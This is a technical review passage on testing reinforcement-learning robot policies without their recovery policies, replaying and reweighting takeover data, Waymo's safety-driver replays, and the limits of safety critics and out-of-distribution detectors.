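The most direct way to find out how a main policy behaves alone is a recovery-off test. Developers copy the policy's parameters at some point in training, freeze the copy, disable the trigger and run complete episodes. The test measures the main-policy return J, the out-of-region rate β and the number of falls without protection, none of which are in the training log. It can also overturn conclusions from protected training. During training, the Go1 robot fell about a tenth as often with one method as with unprotected PPO, but that method's main policies fell more often than PPO's when run alone.

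### Choices that affect the result

During training, the Go1's policy picks each joint target at random around an average value. A test can keep this randomness or always use the average. β and J are defined for the policy with its randomness, so measuring them requires sampled actions. A finished robot would more likely use the averages, in which case a test with average actions better predicts its behaviour. Daneshmand and colleagues ran both kinds of test. PPO's results give a rough idea of the difference, because PPO has no recovery policy and so its training episodes are already equivalent to tests with sampled actions. On HalfCheetah, its return was 3,277 with sampled actions and 3,525 with average ones. On Ant, the returns were 289 and 299. Both differences are well within the spread between runs.

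All three robots start each episode upright and inside the safe region, so the test finds only problems that the policy itself causes. If people or obstacles will bump the robot, it also needs tests with bumps. The Go1 gets a new random speed command in each episode, so a five-episode test covers only five commands.

Daneshmand and colleagues ran five test episodes every four updates, which is far too few to judge a single version of the policy. If a policy falls in 12% of episodes, there is a 53% chance that five episodes will contain no fall. Five episodes without a fall give a 95% upper confidence limit of 45% on the fall rate. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 episodes without a fall.

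Frequent small tests are still useful because their results can be pooled. Four updates correspond to 32,768 training steps, or about five and a half minutes of Go1 time. Over the last fifth of training, the tests add up to about 490 episodes per Go1 run and 245 per run on the other two robots. The pooled average is much less noisy, but it covers a series of slightly different policies, so a late deterioration could go unnoticed. Anyone who plans to use the final policy should test it separately with many more episodes.

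### Results on three robots

Daneshmand and colleagues averaged the sampled-action tests over the last fifth of training and over ten runs per robot:

| Robot | Return with recovery available | Return alone | Return gap | Recovery rate, α | Falls per episode alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | −6 | 0.000 | 0.12 |
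| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 584 | 0.048 | 0.39 |

The Go1 still needs its recovery policy after training. Without it, the return drops by 11% and the robot falls in 39% of ten-second episodes, or about once every 20 seconds of walking. In this set of runs, the robot fell 911 times per run while training with the recovery policy on. Each run has at least 16,000 episodes, so that is at most 0.057 falls per episode, even with the clumsy early policies included. The trained main policy alone therefore fell about seven times as often per episode as the two policies together did during training.

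Ant's result is easier to misread because its return gap is practically zero, yet the main policy falls in about one episode in eight. The gap shows only that the recovery policy makes no difference to the score. If falls are equally likely at any moment, they reduce the return by about 6%, or roughly 190 points. A recovery policy that prevented them would have raised the protected return by about that much, but the protected return is 6 points lower than the unprotected one. The recovery policy was therefore probably preventing very few falls by then, which makes sense because the trigger leaves a margin of only 4 centimetres.

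The average gap can also hide differences between runs, because the main policy may do slightly better without the recovery policy in some runs and slightly worse in others, and these differences cancel out. The average absolute gap was 9.3 on Ant and 1.0 on HalfCheetah. On Ant it drifted upwards late in training.

### Measured time outside the region

To measure β directly, Daneshmand and colleagues tested each run's final policy over 20 episodes with the recovery policy switched off and recorded the share of steps outside the final safe region. The average share was 0.032 on the Go1, 0.00024 on Ant and zero on HalfCheetah.

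The Go1's figure had a standard deviation of 0.034 across the ten runs, larger than the average, so some policies must have left the region much more than others. On Ant, six of the ten policies never left it during the test.

The Go1 spent less time outside the region with the recovery policy switched off (0.032) than with it on (0.048). One possible reason is that its normal gait returns it to the region faster than the recovery policy does. Another is that the recovery rate covers the last fifth of training, when the radius was still growing from 0.17 to 0.20, while the test used the final radius. A third, more worrying possibility is that falls lowered the test figure, because a fall ends the episode and the robot then stops adding steps outside the region.

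As in the two-state example, β is a poor measure of danger unless it is reported with a count of falls. On Ant, the measured rate corresponds to about a quarter of a step outside the region per episode. Ant fell 0.12 times per episode, so it spent about two steps, or a tenth of a second, outside the region for every fall. The Go1 spent about 65 steps outside for every fall. A step outside the region was therefore about 30 times as likely to end in a fall on Ant, even though Ant had a much lower β.

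Another remedy is to count a fallen robot as outside the region for the rest of its planned episode. If the risk of falling is constant over time, this raises Ant's share of time outside the region from 0.02% to about 6%, and the Go1's from 3% to about 24%.

The β measurements also allow a weak check of SafeExplorer's return-gap bound. HalfCheetah can't be used for this because its final region contains every state short of a fall, which makes β zero by construction, so Daneshmand and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. On Ant, the bound is 48 points and the measured gap is 9.3. On the Go1, the bound is 6,400 and the measured gap is 585.

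However, this comparison mixes discounted and undiscounted returns. The bound limits the gap between discounted returns, which can't exceed 1,000 here. The measured returns run into the thousands, so they must be undiscounted. Repeating the bound's derivation for an undiscounted episode of 1,000 steps gives a limit of about 4,800 on Ant. The measured gap is within that limit too, but almost any gap would be.

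### The recovery rate as a stand-in for the gap

Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the recovery rate α rises and falls with the return gap, so developers could monitor α instead of switching the recovery policy off. The end-of-training figures fit this claim, since the gap is near zero on the two robots whose recovery rate is near zero, and it is positive on the Go1.

Three robots are very little evidence, and two of them add almost none. The recovery policy no longer acts on HalfCheetah and hardly acts on Ant, so the returns with and without it must agree, however good or bad the main policy is. The two returns differ only on the Go1.

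During the Go1's training, the gap shrank from about 1,750 when the safe region was small to 584 at the end, and the recovery rate also fell. But a growing radius and a more skilful policy would each reduce both numbers, so the shared decline doesn't establish that one predicts the other. Walker2D, a fourth simulated robot, offers some support for that link, with larger gaps at higher recovery rates. A better test would hold the radius fixed and compare runs on the same robot. The ten Go1 runs differ in both quantities (standard deviations of 222 points for the gap and 0.009 for the recovery rate), so one could check whether runs with more takeovers also have larger gaps.

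Even if α predicted lost reward perfectly, it would not necessarily predict other failures, such as falls. In Ant, the recovery rate rounds to zero and there is no measurable reward gap, yet the agent falls in one out of eight episodes.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

A recovery-off test compares main policies directly, whether or not they trained with a recovery policy. The table gives average-action results for PPO, the two ports, SafeExplorer without its imitation of successful takeovers, and full SafeExplorer.

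| Method | Return, HalfCheetah | Return, Ant | Return, Go1 | Test falls, Ant | Test falls, Go1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 3,525 | 299 | 3,555 | 939 | 1,113 |
| Relabelling port | 2,341 | 83 | 1,926 | 972 | 1,593 |
| Relabelling and penalty port | 4,756 | 70 | 126 | 974 | 1,951 |
| SafeExplorer without imitation | 3,421 | 433 | 3,196 | 688 | 1,310 |
| SafeExplorer | 4,585 | 3,124 | 4,821 | 90 | 912 |

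The fall counts seem to cover roughly one test episode per update throughout training, so they don't measure the finished policy alone. The highest counts, 974 and 1,951, almost equal the number of updates in a run (about 976 on Ant and 1,953 on the Go1). These runs used trigger radii of 3.2 on HalfCheetah, 0.56 on Ant and 0.1 on the Go1, which differ from those in the main experiments.

On the Go1, the relabelling port fell much less often than PPO in training, but more often than PPO when tested without its recovery policy. Its good training record came from the recovery policy, and its main policies had learned less about staying upright than policies trained without protection.

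On Ant, the main policy worked alone when it was trained to imitate successful takeovers (a return of 3,124) but not without that imitation (433). Penalising takeovers didn't have this effect. The port that subtracts a point for every recovery step earned 70 alone on Ant and 126 on the Go1, although it did well on HalfCheetah.

A penalty can work in other designs. In *CBF-RL*, Yang and colleagues trained an agent with both a filter and a penalty, and it did well without the filter. This combination also lost the least performance overall when they disturbed the dynamics. Correcting single actions is easier than recovering a falling robot, which may explain part of the contrast.

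### SAILR's deployment tests

SafeExplorer's tests check a system that keeps its recovery policy. Wagener and colleagues designed SAILR (2021) to produce a main policy that could do without one, so they treated performance without overrides as a central result. Throughout training, they measured violations with overrides on, and return and safety with overrides off.

Their first task used a simulated point robot that earned reward for moving fast along a circle of radius 5, but had to stay within 2.5 of the centre line. Parts of the circle lie outside this strip, so following it all the way round breaks the constraint. The recovery policy braked the robot. To estimate its risk, Wagener and colleagues tried a neural network, an accurate model of the robot and a model with half the robot's true mass. All three versions of SAILR achieved higher returns than the competing methods, with fewer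 violations in training and greater safety without overrides.

Those versions used a smoothed safety cost that starts to rise before the robot reaches the boundary. With a plain cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, only the accurate model gave both safe training and good returns afterwards. With the wrong mass and the plain cost, the robot became less safe without overrides as training went on, so a single test early in that run would have overestimated its safety.

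The second task was a half-cheetah that earned reward for running forward while keeping one part of its body between 0.4 and 1.0 in height. One trigger, the height rule, predicted the height one step ahead, and the other used a planner that looked 16 steps ahead. Main policies trained with the one-step trigger were unsafe without the recovery policy, despite a perfect training record. Those trained with the planning trigger were consistently safe alone, even when the planner's model had the wrong mass, probably because looking further ahead let the trigger intervene while the main policy still had an acceptable alternative.

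Wagener and colleagues also varied the penalty for an override. Larger penalties made the main policy safer on its own but reduced its return. With the planning trigger, any penalty above zero was enough for the policy to learn to be safe, whereas the one-step trigger needed a fairly large one. Training with the one-step trigger produced no violations, so a developer who looked only at that count would have had no reason to raise the penalty.

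### The cost of testing a real robot

SafeExplorer and SAILR ran all their recovery-off tests in simulation, where a fall does no damage. On hardware, SafeExplorer's testing schedule would cause more falls than the training it was meant to monitor. A Go1 run includes about 490 tests of five episodes each, or about 2,440 episodes. Even if every version of the policy fell as rarely as the final ones, the tests would cause about 950 falls, compared with 911 during training.

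Developers who train on hardware can instead test a copy of the policy in simulation. The simulator then has to predict how the robot behaves outside the safe region, and its errors may go unnoticed because the main policy has never acted there on the real robot. A harness or padded floor reduces damage in real tests, but a harness that takes some of the robot's weight also changes how the robot moves. If developers do test on hardware, it makes sense to do so rarely, on a version of the policy they are considering for use, and only after a simulated test and a low rate of first exits suggest that the robot won't fall often.

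### Permanent or temporary recovery

Whether a recovery-off test is appropriate depends partly on whether the recovery policy will stay. Daneshmand and colleagues plan to keep theirs, and the Go1's results support that choice. On this view, the 0.39 falls per episode come from a system that nobody intends to run. But their paper isn't entirely consistent, because it also calls the main-policy return the quantity relevant to deployment, which would make the recovery-off test the main one.

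Other recent work also supports a permanent safety layer. *FAITH* (2026) trains a main policy through a safety filter, with no safety term in the reward, and evaluates the policy and filter together. It argues that a single policy trained for both reward and safety receives conflicting signals, while a separate filter lets the main policy learn the task and adapt to the filter's interventions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that, with a perfect filter, a main policy can ignore safety during training and still match the best long-run performance that any safe policy could achieve.

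The same result is a reason not to remove the filter. A policy that was never trained to account for safety can't be expected to be safe alone, so a recovery-off test could show it failing badly even though the complete system works as intended. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* searches for the safe action closest to the one the main policy proposed, and uses a fallback policy if it finds none. A main policy trained this way can come to rely on small corrections that it no longer gets when the filter is removed.

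Wagener and colleagues give a practical reason for making protection temporary: it may depend on resources that are available only during training. For example, each half-cheetah run with their planning-based recovery policy took 24 hours on a 64-core server, and a small robot can't carry that much computing power. The same applies when the recovery policy is a person or relies on cameras installed around a laboratory. The main policy will then eventually have to act alone, so it needs to be tested without the recovery policy, however much protected data there is.

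If the recovery policy will stay in use, the main test should cover the complete system, with the final policy and a fixed trigger radius. A recovery-off test in simulation is still worth running, because it shows what would happen if a broken sensor, a software fault or a delayed command stopped the recovery policy from working. Without that protection, the Go1 would fall about every 20 seconds.

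## Replaying and reweighting takeover data

Testing a real robot with recovery turned off causes falls, but ordinary training already produces thousands of takeovers that developers can study at no extra risk. *Replay* copies the state at the start of a takeover into a simulator and runs either policy from there, so its results are only as good as the simulator. *Reweighting* needs no simulator. It changes how much each logged step counts so that data from one policy can help evaluate another, but it fails for the kind of recovery policy that protects the Go1.

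### Two questions about one exit

A replay needs the robot's full physical state at the exit, including the angle and speed of every joint. The Go1's 49 numbers are nearly enough, since they omit little besides its horizontal position. The developer runs the recovery policy and the main policy separately from that state, each until the robot returns to the safe region or falls. These runs test whether the recovery policy works and whether the main policy could have recovered without the takeover.

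| | Recovery policy returns to the region | Recovery policy falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main policy returns to the region | Unnecessary takeover | Takeover caused a fall |
| Main policy falls | Takeover prevented a fall | Neither policy could help |

The training log shows only which column a takeover belongs to, so replay has to supply the row.

The main policy acts partly at random, so the developer needs to run it many times from each exit. If the robot falls in 12 of 20 runs, the main policy's chance of falling from that exit is roughly 60%. The developer should use the parameters the policy had at the exit, because a later version may have learned from that takeover.

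Replay can also estimate how protected episodes would have gone under the main policy alone. The log covers the main policy up to the first exit, and the simulator can run it from there to the end of the episode. Averaging over all episodes, including those without an exit, gives estimates of β, the main-policy return and the fall rate. Simulator errors affect only the part of an episode after the first exit.

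Daneshmand and colleagues replayed only the recovery policy, so nobody has measured how many of the Go1's takeovers were necessary, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Late in training, the Go1 left the region about once per 400 steps of main-policy control, and in the recovery-off tests it fell about once per 2,000 steps. If it left the region equally often in both settings, about one exit in five would have led to a fall, and the other takeovers would have been unnecessary. The true share of necessary takeovers could be higher, because one stumble can produce several exits.

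### Replays of the recovery policy

For each robot, Daneshmand and colleagues took one training run of the full SafeExplorer method and one of a version without outcome-gated imitation, the term that teaches the main policy to copy successful takeovers. They restarted the recovery policy from every logged exit and counted how often it completed the takeover without falling.

| Robot | Exits, full method | Survived | Exits, no imitation | Survived |
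| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 80,546 | 99.8% | 338,671 | 100.0% |
| Ant | 16,366 | 91.3% | 35,150 | 70.4% |
| Go1 | 94,212 | 97.0% | 255,881 | 97.4% |

On HalfCheetah and the Go1, the run with imitation had far fewer exits but about the same survival rate. On Ant, it had fewer exits and a higher survival rate. The recovery policy failed to recover from about 1,400 exits with imitation and about 10,400 without it.

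Both Ant runs used the same recovery policy, so the difference must come from the states in which it took over. Daneshmand and colleagues think that imitation steers the main policy towards states where Ant's weak recovery policy succeeds. The timing of the exits could also explain part of the gap, because Ant's trigger radius grows during training and late exits therefore start much closer to a fall. The full method had almost no takeovers late in training, whereas the version without imitation still relied on the recovery policy, so more of that version's exits may have come at large radii. Comparing exits at equal radii would show whether timing contributed to the gap.

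With so many exits, the sampling error within each run is at most half a percentage point. This doesn't include differences between runs, so a second pair of Ant runs might show a larger or smaller gap.

### Screening a recovery policy before training

These replays ran in the simulator that had produced the exits, with the same deterministic recovery policy, so they should mostly repeat the original outcomes. A log of how each takeover ended would give nearly the same survival rates. Saved states are more useful for testing a recovery policy that has not yet been used in a takeover.

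Daneshmand and colleagues replayed takeover states on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot that falls quickly. When trained with PPO and no recovery policy, it fell about once every 210 steps. They let the robot move without assistance and saved its state whenever it first crossed a chosen trigger distance, collecting 200 states for each distance. When the robot was left uncontrolled, 88 to 97% of these states led to a fall within about 15 to 20 steps. They then started each candidate recovery policy from the saved states. A policy's *catch rate* is the share of these states from which it returned the robot to the safe region.

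To find out whether the catch rate predicts safety in training, they trained main policies with three different recovery policies and the same trigger, with ten runs of 8 million steps for each:

| Recovery policy | Falls in training | Final reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
| 97% catch rate | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% catch rate | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% catch rate | 115,608 | 30 |

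The best recovery policy cut falls by a factor of 3.94 (95% interval 3.27 to 4.78) but reduced the reward by a quarter. The other two recovery policies produced about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy, probably because the trigger was tight. It gave them control in many states, including some where the main policy might not have fallen, and the main policy got so little useful practice that it never learned to walk.

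The recovery policy with a catch rate of 72% did not help, though that rate may sound adequate. A sample of 200 states is large enough to detect this problem, since a measured rate of 97% has a margin of error of only about three points. But three recovery policies on one robot are too few to show where between 72% and 97% a policy starts to help. The policies' training scores did not predict which one would work.

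Catch rates are not comparable with the survival rates from the SafeExplorer replays, because the screen uses only states close to failure, while the replays include every exit, many of them harmless. Ant's 91.3% is therefore not evidence that its recovery policy would rank near the top of the Walker2D table.

The screen also provides little information about the main policy. The 88 to 97% figure shows that the states are dangerous, but it doesn't show that a particular main policy would fall from them, because "left uncontrolled" need not mean "left to the main policy". Even with the 97% recovery policy, the trained main policy earned only 260 when it ran alone, compared with 861 for PPO. A high catch rate also doesn't help if the trigger fires too late, as it did with some of Walker2D's other trigger settings.

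### Reweighting the log

The standard form of reweighting is *importance sampling*. Suppose that a robot stumbles in the same way 100 times, and the recovery policy μ chooses at random between bracing (80% of the time) and taking a step (20%). The main policy π would choose each half the time. Every logged outcome gets the weight

w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

which is the main policy's probability of choosing that action divided by the recovery policy's.

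| Action | Times logged | Falls | Weight | Weighted falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brace | 80 | 4 | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Step | 20 | 6 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | 15 |

The recovery policy fell 10 times in 100. Reweighting those results gives 17.5 falls in 100 for the main policy, without having to run it. This estimate is correct because half of the main policy's choices carry a 5% risk of falling and half carry a 30% risk.

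Suppose instead that the recovery policy always braces. The log contains 100 braces, 5 of which end in falls. Each has a weight of 0.5, so the estimate is 2.5%. The true answer is still 17.5%, but the log has no information about stepping, and no choice of weights can supply it. Importance sampling therefore needs overlap between the two policies.

The deterministic recovery policies of the Go1, Ant and HalfCheetah provide no action probabilities, so the reweighting ratio is undefined. A common safeguard is to cap very large weights, but Daneshmand and colleagues point out that this can't help when there is no ratio to cap.

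Adding randomness to the recovery policy creates some overlap, but the estimate may still rest on very little data. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*:

(∑w)² / ∑w²

This is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would give the same precision. In the example with 80 braces and 20 steps it is 100²/156.25 = 64, so reweighting loses the equivalent of about a third of the data. The loss is much larger for whole takeovers, because the weights of their steps multiply. If a robot faced this choice independently at each of 20 steps, the usable share would be 0.64²⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. The 94,212 takeovers in the Go1 run would give about as much precision as 13 equally weighted ones.

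Daneshmand and colleagues measured the problem by rerunning SafeExplorer with recovery policies that sampled their actions at random. On HalfCheetah, the effective sample size never exceeded 0.5% of the recovery steps, so 1,000 steps were equivalent to at most five. On the Go1, it stayed below 3% and fell as low as 0.007%. Including the reweighted recovery steps made the policy gradient's variance on HalfCheetah up to 8 trillion times that of the masked gradient, which leaves those steps out. Training with capped weights reduced Ant's reward by 40% and the Go1's by 7%, and made no clear difference on HalfCheetah.

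These experiments concern gradients, so the variance figure and the lost reward do not directly show how large the error would be in evaluating the main policy. The effective sample sizes still apply, because evaluation would use the same ratios. Evaluating whole takeovers would be even harder, because it would require multiplying the weights across steps, while the gradient calculation used each step's weight separately.

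More overlap between the two policies would improve the reweighted estimates but weaken the protection, because the recovery policy would sometimes have to take the actions the main policy would have taken, including those that lead to falls.

### After a safety driver takes over

Developers of self-driving cars face the same question on public roads, where the driving software is the main policy and a human safety driver is the recovery policy. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo replayed safety drivers' takeovers. The data come mainly from 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained driver behind the wheel.

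Each replay restores the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It then feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving at the time, and simulates where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. Waymo avoided newer software because it had benefited from lessons learned in those takeovers.

The simulation next checks whether the car's new path crosses the recorded path of any other road user. A crossing does not prove that they would have collided, because the other road user was reacting to the safety driver. Suppose the software starts braking for a pedestrian, but the safety driver sees that the pedestrian will not cross and keeps driving. The car behind has no reason to slow down, so in a simple replay it runs into the braking car. In reality, its driver would probably have braked. In such cases, Waymo therefore replaces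 the recorded road user with a model of how people react, including their response time and ability to brake or swerve.

The 6.1 million miles, plus 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel, produced 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the simulated contacts also happened in reality, but would have been somewhat worse without the takeover. A record of real contacts alone would therefore have left out 27 of the 47, including five of the eight most serious, those in which an airbag did or would have gone off.

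Schwall and colleagues also report that more than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Only a tiny fraction of the takeovers were related to safety, so this figure does not show that safety drivers almost never needed to intervene for safety. The share of safety-related takeovers that prevented a contact could be far higher than the share for all takeovers, but it cannot be determined from the published figures.

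The simulation may count too many or too few contacts, because another driver might have avoided a collision that the model predicted, or might have been distracted and caused one it did not predict. Waymo's model gives only one reaction per situation, and Schwall and colleagues suggest that a range of reactions with probabilities would be better. The reaction models are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check the results.

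A replay should start at the driver's first input rather than at the logged switch-off. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers of cars with driver-assistance systems, and analysed 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 65.6% of the analysed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. A replay that starts at the switch-off would therefore often include part of the human rescue, making the automated system look safer than it was.

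*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) does not replay takeovers. It reports trials of two reinforcement-learning drivers on a real car and counts every intervention by the safety driver as a safety violation. In one scenario there were 16 interventions in 20 trials with one driver and 4 in 20 with the other. This method is simple and avoids simulator error, but it treats every takeover as necessary, so a nervous safety driver would make good software look dangerous. Waymo has since described tests that do not depend on takeovers. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) sets up conflicts in which another road user's behaviour forces the car into an urgent evasive manoeuvre. Such tests can cover dangerous situations that rarely occur on the road, but only those that somebody has thought of.

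### How simulator error limits replay

SafeExplorer's robots exist only in simulation, so a replay can restore their states almost perfectly. A real robot's sensors measure its state with some error, which grows if the robot's body is unstable. For a rigid pole balanced on its lower end, with its mass 0.3 metres above the ground (the Go1's normal height), an uncorrected tilt error of 1 degree grows to about 9 degrees in half a second. A policy that keeps correcting the robot's balance will limit this growth, but a small error can still change the outcome when the robot is close to falling.

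The simulator's model of the world also adds errors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists rare physical events, the behaviour of motors and people's responses among what ordinary simulation fails to capture. The errors grow when the model has to predict what other people do. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how drivers brake after a takeover and used it to predict the distance to the car ahead over five seconds. The median error was 1.34 metres when the model was given the other car's actual movements and 1.84 metres when it had to predict those too.

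Such errors are hard to measure for events that never happened. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tests models that generate video of what would have followed a different driving decision. Real driving data shows only one outcome per situation, so the test uses the driving simulator CARLA, which can rerun the same scene with the other decision. The other vehicle follows a fixed script in both runs, so it does not react to the change. A good score therefore means that a model's predictions match CARLA's outcomes, which may differ from those in real traffic.

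Developers who train on hardware can partly check their simulator by replaying the recovery policy from real exits and comparing the simulated outcomes with the logged ones. If the real robot survived 97% of its takeovers and the simulated one survives 80%, the simulator is not ready for use. Even if the outcomes match closely, this does not test the simulator's predictions for the main policy outside the region, which developers need to judge whether a takeover was necessary. As a precaution, they can repeat each replay with different values for friction, mass and motor delay. If the main policy falls in 5% of runs on a grippy floor and 70% on a slightly slippery one, they cannot tell from the replay whether the robot needed rescuing.

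## Safety critics and out-of-distribution detectors

Researchers have developed two kinds of learned signal to warn of harm while there is still time to prevent it, whereas replays examine a takeover afterwards. A safety critic estimates how likely a violation is, and an out-of-distribution detector measures how unfamiliar a situation is, whether or not it is dangerous. Both usually learn from data in which a recovery policy was active, so their outputs do not necessarily describe the main policy alone.

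### One update of a safety critic

Recovery RL's critic moves its risk estimate Q(s, a) towards the target c + (1 − c)γQ(s′, a′), where c is 1 if a violation has occurred and 0 otherwise. Suppose a robot arm nudges a block without toppling anything, so c = 0, and the critic's estimate for that action is 0.20. If γ is 0.85 and the estimate for the next state and action is 0.60, the target is 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51. The gap is 0.31, and the training loss is half its square, 0.048. An update that closes a tenth of the gap raises the estimate to 0.231. Because the critic is a neural network, the same update also shifts its estimates for similar states and actions, including some that the robot has never tried.

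The discount factor γ affects how early the warning comes, because a violation that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk of γᵏ. Thananjeyan and colleagues used values between 0.5 and 0.85, so their critic's output is well below the undiscounted probability of a violation unless the violation is imminent. In one version of the block task, with γ = 0.85 and a risk limit of 0.35, an accurate critic would trigger a takeover six steps before a certain violation. In the maze, with γ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.15, it would trigger one only two steps before. Raising γ gives earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that when γ was too high, large risk estimates spread so far from the obstacles that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

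### Whose risk the critic estimates

The next action a′ in the target determines which policy's risk the critic learns. Suppose that after the nudge, the main policy proposes to keep pushing, with a risk of 0.60, while the recovery policy would lift the arm, with a risk of 0.10. The proposed action's risk exceeds the limit of 0.35, so the mixed policy lifts the arm. Since the critic learns from the mixed policy, the target is 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.085 instead of 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51. The estimate for the nudge therefore falls, even though the main policy alone would have kept pushing, which is dangerous.

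A developer could train a second critic that always uses the main policy's proposal as a′. This is a trivial change to the formula, but overridden proposals were never executed, so the log doesn't contain their consequences and the second critic would have to extrapolate their risk from other actions.

Overrides also affect which errors the first critic can correct. If it underestimates the risk of a dangerous action, the robot may carry out the action, and the resulting violation raises the estimate. But if it overestimates the risk of a harmless action, the recovery policy blocks the action every time, so the robot never gets the experience that would lower the estimate. The false alarm can persist throughout training unless data from similar actions happen to correct it.

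The critic needs accidents to correct its low estimates, and a good recovery policy makes accidents rare. It therefore has to learn much of what it knows about danger from the examples supplied before training. In the block task, only 363 of the 20,000 stored steps contained a violation. The surgical robot's data had a higher share, 649 of 6,000, yet its critic missed the danger in every violation that occurred during training.

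*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a more extreme version of the problem, in which a critic trains only on data from a safety policy. For a robot handling a bag, the safest behaviour may be never to grasp it. The critic then learns how well the safety policy avoids failure, but has little data on actions such as dragging the bag across a table, which it has to assess once the robot starts its task.

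A poorly trained safety policy can make late warnings worse. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), every mistake on a cart-pole balancing task happened after the safety policy had taken over, because the switch came too late. Results depended heavily on pretraining. One safety policy made no mistakes in three runs, while the worst made more than 25.

Models that predict whole scenes can have a similar blind spot. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) started video-generating models from moments shortly before real collisions. The models mostly generated futures without a crash, for example by making the car in front accelerate away. A recovery trigger based on such predictions would not activate before the collision.

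### Measuring unfamiliarity

A safety critic's output looks equally precise whether the critic was trained on thousands of similar examples or none. Out-of-distribution detectors use several methods to try to distinguish these cases.

The simplest out-of-distribution detectors measure how far a state is from earlier data. The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a state is from the average, scaling each measurement by how much it normally varies and allowing for correlations between measurements. If a robot's height usually varies by 1 centimetre and its roll by 3 degrees, independently of each other, a body 2 centimetres below its average height and rolled 9 degrees from its average angle has a squared distance of (2/1)² + (9/3)² = 13. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest state in the training data. *Density* methods estimate how common each kind of state is and give rare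 ones a high score, but these estimates become unreliable when the state has many dimensions.

*Ensemble disagreement* compares the estimates of several models trained from different starting points or on different samples of the data. If five critics all estimate a risk of about 0.1, their agreement suggests that the data support the estimate. If their estimates range from 0.05 to 0.9, the data probably provide little information about that action. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses an ensemble of critics to check whether a new environment is within a policy's training distribution, without first letting the policy act there. The weakness of this method is that models trained on similar data can all make the same mistake.

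*Evidential uncertainty* needs only one network, which outputs a prediction together with the strength of the evidence for it. In *SEVI*, the uncertainty has the form

uncertainty = v / n

where v is the estimated noise in the training target and n behaves like a number of observations. With v = 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.5 when n is 1 and 0.05 when n is 10. Training penalises a high n when the prediction is wrong. The value of n is still a learned output, so it can be too high in a situation unlike anything in the data.

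Other detectors predict the next state and compare their prediction with the actual result. They can detect a change in the physics, such as a heavier load, even when each individual state looks normal. However, unlike the other methods, they can score an action only after the robot has carried it out.

### Does detection prevent accidents?

An unfamiliar situation may be harmless. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary episodes. They then changed the task in five ways, ran 100 episodes of each version, and counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

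Haider and colleagues compared three detectors: one based on the nearest known state, one on predicted sequences of states, and one, called PEDM, on an ensemble of models that predict the next state. Each raised an alarm when its score was above the 99th percentile for ordinary data. To check whether alarms came in time, they reran every dangerous episode to find the last moment when stopping the arm would have prevented the drop. The table shows the results for PEDM, the best detector overall, with the published rates converted to episode counts.

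| Change to the task | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by stopping | Alarm in time | Alarms in other episodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the edge of the table | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

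PEDM gave a timely alarm in 122 of the 151 preventable cases, but it also raised an alarm in 227 of the 302 episodes without a dangerous drop. The latter alarms correctly signalled unfamiliar conditions, because the task had changed, but they were false alarms as warnings of danger.

A detector can score well on *AUROC*, the usual measure of detector quality, and still give false alarms or react too late to prevent a failure. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed step has a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. PEDM's AUROC for the moving box was 0.98, yet it raised an alarm in every harmless episode and in time for only 20 of the 68 dangerous ones. A better detector could have prevented at most seven more drops, because stopping the arm would not have prevented the other 41. With the heavy box, stopping the arm would have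 prevented all 30 drops, but for 17 of them the alarm came too late or not at all.

### Alarm times and false alarms in newer benchmarks

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning has no ready-made labels for unfamiliar situations, so researchers usually test detectors by adding artificial faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander with nine kinds of fault. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took an average of 272 out of a possible 334 steps to raise an alarm. The study set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in a set of fault-free data, so most abnormal scores fell below it. A detector based on recent averages and fluctuations had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.839, but took only 49 steps.

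Some detectors' scores rose towards the end of an episode even when nothing was wrong. One detector had an AUROC of 0.901 at distinguishing steps after the fault from steps before it, but 0.539, little better than chance, at distinguishing them from steps at the same moments of a fault-free episode.

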